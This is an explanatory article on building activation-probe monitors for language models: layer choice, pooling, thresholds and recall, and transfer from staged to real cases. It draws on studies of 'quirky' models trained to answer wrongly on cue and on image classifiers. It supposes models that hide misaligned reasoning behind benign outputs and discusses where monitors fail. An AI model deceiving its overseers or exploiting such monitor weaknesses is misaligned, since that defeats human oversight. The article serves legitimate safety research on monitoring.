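# When a more accurate probe makes a worse safety monitor

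## How an activation probe becomes a safety monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal state and predicts some property of what the network is processing. In a chatbot, the property might be that the answer being written is deceptive, or that the user's request is harmful. A probe becomes a monitor when an operator sets a threshold and flags every interaction that scores above it. Probes are attractive mainly because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a language model, which already computes its internal state to answer. A second language model that reads every conversation can double that cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing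 the same job. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe reads the network's activations at one layer. Its builder usually chooses the layer by trying all of them and keeping the one where the probe scores best on examples not used in training.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of processing steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80. For probes, an activation is the vector at one token position after one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, this vector has 8,192 numbers. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give a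 layer's depth as a percentage of the total, so layer 40 of 80 is at 50%.

Each layer reads the vector that reaches it, computes something and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 20 therefore reads the accumulated output of twenty layers, which may still include much of what the early layers added.

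The contents of the stream change from layer to layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes a sequence of stages in between, based on experiments that deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features from the context, and probes improve quickly there while the model makes little progress towards predicting the next word. From about halfway, the model converts these features into predictions, and the last layers remove features that are no longer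 needed for the prediction.

Lad and his co-authors present this as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated it by reporting that exact wording has the most influence around the middle of the network, and that texts separate cleanly by meaning only in later layers. A probe builder therefore cannot assume that the middle layer represents meaning.

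### The linear probe

Most probes are linear. For an activation x, the probe computes

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its matching entry. The number b shifts all scores equally. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

The two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the difference-in-means method. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-in-means method needs no fitting. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the deceptive examples and μ⁻ is the average activation of the honest ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out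 in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that when the examples are matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair have in common.

Difference in means and logistic regression can give quite different directions. Suppose that deceptive and honest answers differ slightly but very reliably in one entry of the activation vector, and strongly but erratically in another. Difference in means puts most of its weight on the erratic entry, because the averages are furthest apart there, while logistic regression can put most of its weight on the reliable entry.

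The practice of fitting a separate linear classifier at every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% on the last block. Later layers make information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, although they cannot contain more of it than earlier layers.

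That result concerned the task ResNet-50 was trained on, and this training pushed its last layer to make those image classes separable. Nothing comparable pushes the last layer of a language model to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. For other properties, probe accuracy often peaks at an earlier layer. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), probes for whether a model's answer was correct did best on validation data 56% to 70% of the way through the layers of five language models.

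### From many tokens to one score

A linear probe gives a score for each token, but a monitor needs one score for a whole request or answer. Pooling combines the token scores into that single score. The simplest method averages over all tokens. Others use only the last token's score, or take the maximum, which lets one alarming passage give the whole text a high score. An attention probe learns a second vector that determines how much each token counts, and its final score is the weighted average of the token scores.

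The best pooling method depends on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, on replies that shared a template and differed mainly in the last word. Last-token pooling worked best on these replies, and averaging diluted the signal. Averaging worked better for detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is scattered through the text.

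The choice of pooling method can make a large difference in deployment. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe with mean pooling on attacks placed inside very long prompts, and it missed 99% of them. When they kept the same training method but pooled by taking the peak of a moving average, the probe missed less than 2% of the attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to almost 14%.

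### Measuring a probe and measuring a monitor

Held-out accuracy is a probe's performance on unseen examples from the same source as its training data. Despite the name, it is often measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a deceptive answer, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Below 0.5, honest answers tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

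AUROC is convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales because it needs no threshold. But a monitor needs a threshold above which it flags a case. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Operators care most about recall at a very low false positive rate, because harmful cases are rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alarms. A monitor that catches 43 of the 100 harmful conversations at that rate gives reviewers more than 230 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches. A false positive rate of 10% would produce almost 100,000 false alarms.

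A good AUROC does not guarantee good recall in this range, because AUROC summarises the ranking over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator would use. The 43% recall in the example comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which reports it for the best probe at a 1% false positive rate, although the paper's probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

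Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 1% takes many harmless examples. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, each round of testing used only 40 to 47 harmless examples to set the threshold. With so few, a single false alarm is a rate of more than 2%, so the "1% threshold" was simply set just above the highest harmless score.

### The usual workflow

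Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B shows how the first steps go in practice.

1. **Collect labelled pairs.** They took 306 true statements and put each into two short conversations. In one, the opening instruction tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and in the other that it is a deceptive one. A user asks for a fact, and the answer is the true statement with its last five words cut off, so that it could still end in a lie. The probe reads only the answer, which is identical in both versions, because the instruction contains the label in plain words.

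2. **Train one probe per layer.** The builder runs the model on every example, saves the activations at all 32 layers, pools them over the tokens and fits a probe at each layer.

3. **Keep the layer with the best held-out score.** Bajwa and Poesio used five-fold cross-validation: they divided the training data into five parts, trained on four, scored the probe on the fifth, and rotated. They kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12. The margin was tiny. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996.

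4. **Set a threshold.** One way is to take a large set of harmless conversations and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, did this with chat data unrelated to deception. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

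5. **Deploy.** A flag can block a response, or it can send the conversation to a more expensive checker. In the Gemini experiments, passing the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model gave a lower error rate than either had alone, though the error bars were wide.

Some builders don't search for the best layer. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model and focused on pooling and training data.

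### Why deployment data differ from training data

The third step evaluates every layer on data that resemble the training set, but a monitor has to work on other data. Transfer is how well a probe performs on a different kind of data without retraining. Performance can drop sharply. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression probe with mean pooling had an AUROC of 1.000 for deception on held-out data, but 0.706 on a set of role-plays in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. None of their other probes did better on the role-plays.

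Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid for deception and harmful intent, because real cases are too rare to fill a training set. Builders stage them instead, by instructing a model to be deceptive or having another model write the dangerous requests. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training examples, and its first attempts used particular words too heavily to signal high stakes. A staged lie also differs from a spontaneous one because someone told the model to lie. A probe can score perfectly on such data by detecting the effects of that instruction, and testing on held-out examples will not reveal this, because the same instruction produced them.

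Labelling is also difficult, because someone has to know that an answer is deceptive before they can label it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues motivate their probes with the case of a model whose outputs look benign while its internal reasoning is misaligned. If reviewers could reliably recognise that case by reading the answer, they would have much less need for a probe. The lies that are most important to catch are therefore the least likely to appear, correctly labelled, in the data that the monitor's builder used to choose a layer.

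Builders can at least test on data that differ from the training set in known ways, as Kramár and colleagues did with all their test sets. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another of the 100 was often much better on the test data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports a starker example of poor selection on validation data. In Llama-3.2-1B, validation selected layer 9 of 16, where the probe's direction was anti-correlated with correctness, so higher scores tended to go with wrong answers.

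A builder who keeps the layer with the best held-out accuracy assumes that a layer that does better on staged examples will also do better on the real ones a monitor must classify.

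## Truth probes in models trained to give wrong answers

There are too few correctly labelled examples of real lies to show whether the layer with the best held-out accuracy is also the best layer for a monitor. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by training models to answer wrongly on cue, so the researchers knew in advance which answers would be false. The study found that when the models answered wrongly, probes in middle layers usually still tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes did not. It also proposed a rule for choosing the layer.

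The study is part of research on "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A capable model may contain information that its answers omit or contradict, and people who cannot check the answers need another way to extract it. A probe is one candidate, if it still works on questions that nobody could label.

### Alice, Bob and the ambiguous label

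Mallen and colleagues assembled 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects including arithmetic, capital cities, book authorship and the sentiment of a text. They fine-tuned (trained a little further) eight base language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a fixed wrong rule when it contains the name Bob.

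Suppose, to take an invented rule, that Bob's sums always come out one too high. The model has to judge whether an equation is correct:

| Equation | Name in the prompt | Truth | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 7 = 19 | Alice | correct | correct |
| 12 + 7 = 20 | Alice | incorrect | incorrect |
| 12 + 7 = 19 | Bob | correct | incorrect |
| 12 + 7 = 20 | Bob | incorrect | correct |
| 12 + 7 = 25 | Bob | incorrect | incorrect |

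The researchers trained their probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the Alice rows, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the training labels fit both equally well. A probe can learn to detect either whether the equation is correct or what the model is about to answer. Held-out Alice examples cannot be used to distinguish the two, however many there are. Only the third and fourth rows can, and the probe's builder is assumed not to have labels for those.

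In the hardest version of the test, the researchers trained the probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the position of a supervisor who can verify an honest model's answers to easy questions and wants to know whether a dishonest model's answers to hard questions are true.

### Probes with and without labels

Some of the probes in the study used logistic regression or difference in means, both described earlier. A third supervised method, linear discriminant analysis, starts from the difference in means and gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each class.

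Other probes use contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each possible answer, such as "12 + 7 = 19? Yes" and "12 + 7 = 19? No". One of the two must be right. A logistic regression probe can take the difference between the two activations as its input, but it still needs labels. Two other methods use contrast pairs to find a direction without labels.

The first of these is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a method that could answer yes-or-no questions from a model's activations alone, because human labels may contain human errors. CCS looks for a probe whose outputs behave as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to one member of the pair and p⁻ the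 probability it gives to the other, CCS minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make it zero. The second term penalizes that probe because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. For the useless probe, they are 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25.

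CCS was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten question-answering datasets. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues prompted the models to give incorrect answers, so it was an obvious candidate to test on the quirky models.

The second unsupervised method, contrastive representation clustering or CRC, is simpler. It takes the difference between the two activations in every pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. EleutherAI, the research group behind several of the studies in this line, showed in a blog post why this direction might have something to do with truth. If a and b are the scores of the two members of a pair along some direction, then

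Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The left side is therefore large when the scores vary a lot from question to question and a high score for one member of a pair goes with a low score for the other. A direction that represents truth would produce both patterns. The method does not identify which end of the direction means "true", so a few labelled examples are needed for that.

Neither formula refers specifically to truth. CCS and CRC could instead find the property "the model would give this answer", which also holds for one member of each pair and not the other.

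### What happened in the middle and at the end

Mallen and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still predicted the correct answer on Bob's, even though the model was about to output something else. In later layers, the probes sometimes predicted the model's output instead. This fits the sequence of stages that Lad and his co-authors proposed, in which the later layers turn features into a prediction of the next word, which is the wrong answer when a quirky model has Bob in its prompt.

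Mallen and colleagues write that late-layer probes scored well on held-out questions from Alice's prompts, but they don't write that these probes scored higher than middle-layer ones. The study is therefore good evidence that a probe can score well on held-out questions and still transfer badly to Bob's prompts. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that picking the top-scoring layer leads a builder to a late one.

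Later work on a related question suggests that the held-out curve may be fairly flat in this region. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict whether a mathematical problem is solvable and another to predict what the model states about its solvability. In most of the models, the AUROC of both kinds of probe peaked in the middle-to-late layers (at layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example) and then levelled off or fell slightly. If the quirky models have curves of the same shape, sampling noise could decide whether the top score falls on a middle layer or a late one. Linear probes could also read both properties at about the same depth, which complicates the idea that a model stores the truth in its middle layers and its intended answer in its last ones.

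The late layers of the quirky models also retained information about the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the true answers as labels, it still reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at the final layer. A linear direction in that layer therefore separates correct from incorrect answers, even on prompts that the model answers wrongly. Probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes missed this direction because the direction for the model's answer fit their training data equally well. An operator could not use the better probe in practice, since training it requires correct labels for the cases in which the model is untruthful. But its accuracy rules out the explanation that the model had discarded the truth by the time it answered.

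For the same reason, it would be misleading to say that late layers have "less information" about truth. Alain and Bengio's image probes measured how easily a classifier can read off a property when it has the right labels. By that measure, the last layer of a quirky model does nearly as well as one could hope. It does poorly only when the training labels are ambiguous and the probe is applied to cases where the two readings of those labels differ.

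### How much of the truth the probes recovered

Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best method overall. It had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones.

Using the model's own output as the estimate of the truth gives an AUROC of 0.53 on Bob's hard questions and 0.87 on Alice's, where the model is trained to answer correctly. The first figure is a floor for the probe's score, because a probe that does no better is no more useful than reading the answer. The second is a reasonable ceiling, since we can't expect a probe to extract much more than the model can state when it answers truthfully. The probe recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap between them, or about three quarters.

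The floor is close to 0.5 rather than 0 because Bob's rules often agree with the truth by coincidence, as in the last row of the table above. Averages over all of Bob's questions therefore understate the difference between a probe that follows the truth and one that follows the output. The difference is clear only on questions where Alice and Bob would answer differently. On those, an AUROC of 1 means the probe always matches Alice's answers, and an AUROC of 0 means it always matches Bob's.

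A score of 0.79 is encouraging evidence that the knowledge is present in the model, but a probe with that score would make a poor monitor. The study did not set a threshold or measure recall at a low false positive rate.

### When a held-out score predicted transfer

Mallen and colleagues also compared each probe's score on held-out data with its score after transfer. The held-out score predicted the transfer score poorly for the supervised probes but well for CCS and CRC.

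The contrast makes sense because supervised probes are fitted to the labels, while CCS and CRC are trained without them. In Alice's prompts, a supervised probe can fit the labels well by following either the truth or the model's answer, so its high score is little evidence of which one it follows. When CCS or CRC agrees with the labels, it has found a direction that stands out in the activations for some other reason. Such a direction may be more likely to persist when the name in the prompt changes.

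Failed probes could account for part of the result. Unsupervised methods sometimes fail completely, and a probe that has found nothing useful will score near 0.5 both on held-out data and after transfer. A few such failures are enough to produce a strong correlation between the two scores. In that case, held-out accuracy would identify the failed probes but would be much less useful for comparing working ones.

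The method that transferred best on average was a supervised one, even though its held-out score was a less reliable guide to how well it would transfer.

### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

A builder in the position that the study imitates has no labelled prompts with Bob and so cannot look up which layer transfers best. Mallen and colleagues proposed choosing the layer with a rule that needs only held-out data of the familiar kind. They called the result the Earliest Informative Layer. It is the first layer ℓ for which

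AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

where "best AUROC" is the highest held-out score at any layer. In words, the rule accepts a loss of up to 5% of the best layer's margin over chance, and in exchange goes as early in the network as it can.

Suppose that a 32-layer model gives these invented held-out scores:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
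| Held-out AUROC | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.965 | 0.96 |

The best held-out AUROC is 0.97, at layer 24. This is 0.47 above chance, and 95% of that margin is 0.4465, so the threshold is 0.9465. Layer 12 is below the threshold and layer 16 is above it, so the rule selects layer 16, at 50% depth. The usual workflow would have kept layer 24, at 75% depth, where the AUROC is 0.02 higher.

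Subtracting 0.5 matters when the probes are weak. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.52, 95% of the raw score would be 0.494, and a layer that did worse than guessing could pass. With the subtraction, the threshold is 0.519. The subtraction also makes the rule strict for weak probes. At a best AUROC of 0.60, a layer may fall short by no more than 0.005, which is less than the random error of most validation sets, so the choice of layer becomes close to arbitrary.

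The rule is meant to have the probe read the activations after the model has worked out the answer but before it has turned the answer into an output. The formula can't confirm this because it uses only where the held-out score rises, and the score can rise early for a bad reason, such as a telltale word in the training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows that very early layers can work poorly. Its standard validation procedure, which differs from this rule, picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 for two lie probes, and these gave weak or near-chance separation on most of the tests.

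Bajwa and Poesio used a similar rule for their deception probe, but without the 5% allowance, so it picks an earlier layer only to break an exact tie. On their nearly flat curve, the Earliest Informative Layer would have been layer 11 or earlier, instead of layer 12.

The rule uses none of Bob's prompts, so the layer in the quirky experiments was chosen without the test data. This makes the 0.79 a fairer number than the peak of a transfer curve would have been. However, the same study introduced the rule and reported results from it on the same models. Other data were needed to tell whether 95% is a good figure in general, or whether the rule beats taking the middle layer.

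### A replication on two more models

Three EleutherAI researchers, one of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the experiment with two new models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024). They were mainly interested in Mamba, a recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They fine-tuned both on 11 of the quirky tasks and chose the layers with the Earliest Informative Layer rule.

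These are the average AUROCs on Bob's hard questions for probes that had learned from Alice's easy ones:

| Method | Labels | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CCS | no | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | no | 0.71 | 0.68 |

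(A summary table in the paper gives 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs in BTLM, but the scores for the separate tasks average 0.71.)

The main finding held up in a network with a different architecture, where probes from truthful contexts still recovered much of the truth in untruthful ones. The ranking of the methods changed, with difference in means, the simplest method, outperforming the best method in the original study and coming first in both models.

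The choice of task made far more difference than the choice of method. In both models, the average over all methods was 0.92 for sentiment and about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring. Small models may be unable to do the harder arithmetic, which would leave a probe no correct answer to recover. But missing knowledge does not explain all of the variation. On BTLM's multiplication task, difference in means reached 0.85, logistic regression 0.48 and linear discriminant analysis 0.31. The knowledge was evidently available, but two of the three supervised methods failed to find it, and linear discriminant analysis even reversed the ranking. Choosing a layer by the rule thus did not prevent a probe from learning the wrong direction.

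Paulo and colleagues also trained the unsupervised methods on a mixture of all the contexts, which included Bob's prompts without labels. Although the training data now included the kind of prompts used for testing, CCS fell to 0.54 in both models, barely above guessing. CRC lost only about 0.02. In a mixture of Alice's and Bob's prompts, truth is no longer the only property that cleanly separates the pairs, and CCS may have learned a different one.

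A further experiment used the probe's outputs from every layer instead of choosing one layer. For each question, the researchers combined these outputs into a list of numbers and measured how far it lay from the lists typical of Alice's easy questions, accounting for how the numbers usually vary together. A large distance suggests that the model is processing the question unusually. Depending on the probing method, this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM. In BTLM it was almost perfect on addition and close to guessing on science questions. An operator could use such a detector to notice unusual processing, but not to determine which answer is true.

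EleutherAI used the quirky models again in the blog post already mentioned, which describes an attempt to improve on CCS and CRC. The new method used a single formula to reward directions that separate true from false examples, give opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and give the same score to paraphrases. The team called the project "largely unsuccessful". At the Earliest Informative Layer, nearly all versions worked about equally well, so the researchers also averaged the transfer AUROC over all layers to distinguish them. On this average, the best versions reached 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for CRC.

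The choice of method may still matter as well as the choice of layer, even though the methods' averages over all layers are close. Those averages include the first few layers, where any method will do badly because there is little for a probe to detect. They also do not isolate the late layers, which a builder might choose by mistake. Methods can differ enormously on a single task even when their averages are close, as they do on BTLM's multiplication task.

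### How far quirky models resemble deceptive ones

A quirky model gives wrong answers because its training examples paired them with the name Bob. The wrong answers serve no goal of the model's, and it has no incentive to make its activations hard to read. Its training even helps the probe, because the model must still be able to give the correct answer when the name is Alice. A probe might have more trouble finding the truth in a model that had learned to mislead people under some other kind of pressure. The experiments therefore show what can go wrong for a probe in a favourable case, where a success is weaker evidence than a failure.

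One way to get closer to real conditions is to use models whose untruthfulness was not created for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does this with Chinese language models that withhold or misstate information on politically sensitive subjects. The researchers tried ten instructions and every layer when training truthfulness probes on these models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they chose layer 47 of 64. That layer is well past the middle, but they were searching for the best configuration and did not test whether an earlier layer would have transferred better.

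The idea of a single best layer may be too simple. *MechELK* (2026), a more recent method for eliciting latent knowledge, selects a layer for each question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it mostly chose layers between 12 and 20 of 32, which agrees with the preference for middle layers. But its most common type of failure, about 42% of all failures, occurred when the relevant knowledge was spread over several layers and none stood out.

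The quirky models were also small. The largest had 12 billion parameters and the two in the replication had about 3 billion each, so the depth at which probes began to follow the output may differ in the models that companies now monitor. The main results are averages over many models and tasks, but an operator has one model and one property to detect. In the replication, the same procedure, logistic regression on BTLM, produced an excellent probe for sentiment (0.96) and a useless one for multiplication (0.48).

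## Image classifiers whose last layers transfer worst

Image classifiers provide evidence that a late-layer probe can score highest on held-out data and still transfer badly, whereas the quirky models showed only the bad transfer. In many image classifiers, probe accuracy on familiar kinds of images rises almost all the way to the last layer, as it did in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, while accuracy on altered images peaks earlier.

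### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers that were much larger than their tasks required, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The early layers did nearly all the work of making the classes linearly separable. In VGG-19, a plain stack of 19 layers, the probe at layer 7 already had at least 95% of the network's final accuracy. The paper calls the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. (The cut-off resembles the Earliest Informative Layer rule.)

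Adding layers to a simple network did not change where the extractor ended, so all the extra layers became part of the tunnel. A harder task made the extractor longer. In the 34-layer ResNet, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

The tunnel layers compress the activations. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably from image to image. They computed it by counting the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that were larger than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the rank fell across the tunnel layers to about ten, the number of classes.

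This resembles neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the last layer of a classifier maps all images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for the different classes spread out at equal angles. Ten points span at most nine dimensions around their common centre, so a fully collapsed layer has a very low rank. For two classes, one measure of collapse is

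V = (s₁² + s₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the classes and s₁² and s₂² are the average squared distances of their members from those averages. If both spreads are 4 and the averages are 4 apart, V is 0.25. If the spreads shrink to 1 and the averages move 8 apart, V drops to about 0.016. With this measure, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, found that a ResNet-18 was most collapsed at its last layer, even on noisy or blurred images.

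When collapse puts every truck at nearly the same point, the layer loses differences between trucks that another task might need, even though this doesn't reduce accuracy on the classes the network learned. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes. Probe accuracy fell in the tunnel as the rank fell, and in most of the experiments the best layer was the last one before the tunnel.

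### When the tunnel is weak or absent

These experiments used small images and few classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked how general the effect was by training 64 networks under varied conditions and probing each on eight unfamiliar datasets. They measured the share of the best layer's accuracy that remained at the last layer. For example, a network with 60% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at its last retains 75%.

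On average over the eight datasets, 39 of the networks retained less than 80%, which the paper counts as a strong tunnel. Another 13 retained 80% to 90%, 8 retained 90% to 95%, and 4 had practically no tunnel. The diversity of the training data made a large difference:

- **Classes.** The number of training classes had the largest effect on the share retained. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per class did much less.
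- **Augmentation.** Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%.
- **Depth.** Going from 11 to 17 layers in one family of networks lowered it from 89% to 69%.

Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. Their revised hypothesis is therefore that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network.

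In one of its examples, a 17-layer network trained on low-resolution images, accuracy on the familiar classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets began to fall at layer 9. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would have selected a layer near 14, so preferring early layers based on held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee a layer that is early enough.

However, both tunnel studies trained a new probe, with correct labels, for every unfamiliar dataset, so they measured how useful a layer's activations are for another task. A monitor's weights are already fixed when it is applied to unfamiliar inputs, and the property it has to detect stays the same. The tunnel effect is therefore only indirect evidence about how a monitor will transfer.

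### Intermediate Layer Classifiers

Uselis and Oh studied a problem closer to the monitor's. They fitted a linear probe, which they called an Intermediate Layer Classifier, at each layer of trained image classifiers, leaving the classifiers' weights unchanged. In the "zero-shot" version, the probes learned only from the network's training data and were tested on images from a different distribution.

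The largest effects appeared on datasets with a built-in shortcut. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, most waterbirds are over water and most landbirds are over land, so the background is a good clue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several shortcuts.

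On these datasets, the researchers reported worst-group accuracy. They grouped the test images by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds over land, and took the lowest accuracy of any group. If the background matched the bird in 95% of images, a classifier that used only the background would have 95% accuracy on held-out images and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

| Dataset | Last layer | Best intermediate layer | Difference in points |
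|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 7.7 |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 26.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 25.2 |

The "last layer" here is the one that feeds the network's own output classifier. On Waterbirds, much of the loss came between the seventh and eighth of eight layers, where the score fell by 7 points. On CelebA, the fifth layer already reached 80.6%.

On images from the training distribution, by contrast, accuracy generally rose with depth and was highest at or near the last layer. A builder who selected a layer by held-out accuracy would therefore tend to choose the last one, which on CelebA would lower worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Compared with the quirky models, this is much more direct evidence that choosing the layer with the best held-out score can produce a probe that transfers badly.

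The effect was much smaller for other kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur or similar damage, the best intermediate layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the last, depending on the network. On four altered versions of ImageNet, the average gains were 2 points each for silhouettes and for images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, 0.91 for photographs that classifiers find difficult, and 0.34 for drawings and other artistic renderings. The ImageNet figures are probably a little too high because the researchers chose the layer using the test images themselves. The figures are also averages over all test images, which hide failures that worst-group accuracy would reveal. Still, the results suggest that depth matters most when the training data contain a strong shortcut.

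### How the better layer was found

For the other datasets, Uselis and Oh kept the test images separate, but they used labelled validation images from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, as well as each probe's learning rate and penalty on large weights. The experiment therefore shows that a better layer existed and that a builder with labelled data from the shifted distribution could find it, but the builder of a deception monitor usually doesn't have such data.

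Uselis and Oh compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, applying the same kinds of damage to both sets of images. The best layer for one dataset was often not the best for the other, so a builder could not simply copy the best layer from a similar problem. The second-to-last layer beat the last one for every kind of damage, but the probes in this comparison had trained on damaged images, unlike a monitor that has seen only the original distribution.

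Earlier layers in these networks produce more numbers per image (8,192 at layer 5 of ResNet-18, compared with 512 at layer 8), which might give their probes an unfair advantage. To test this, the researchers reduced every layer to 512 numbers and trained the probes on damaged CIFAR-10 images. Layer 6 still had the best accuracy, at 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for layer 8, so size was evidently not the main reason for the difference.

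### Was the information missing or misused?

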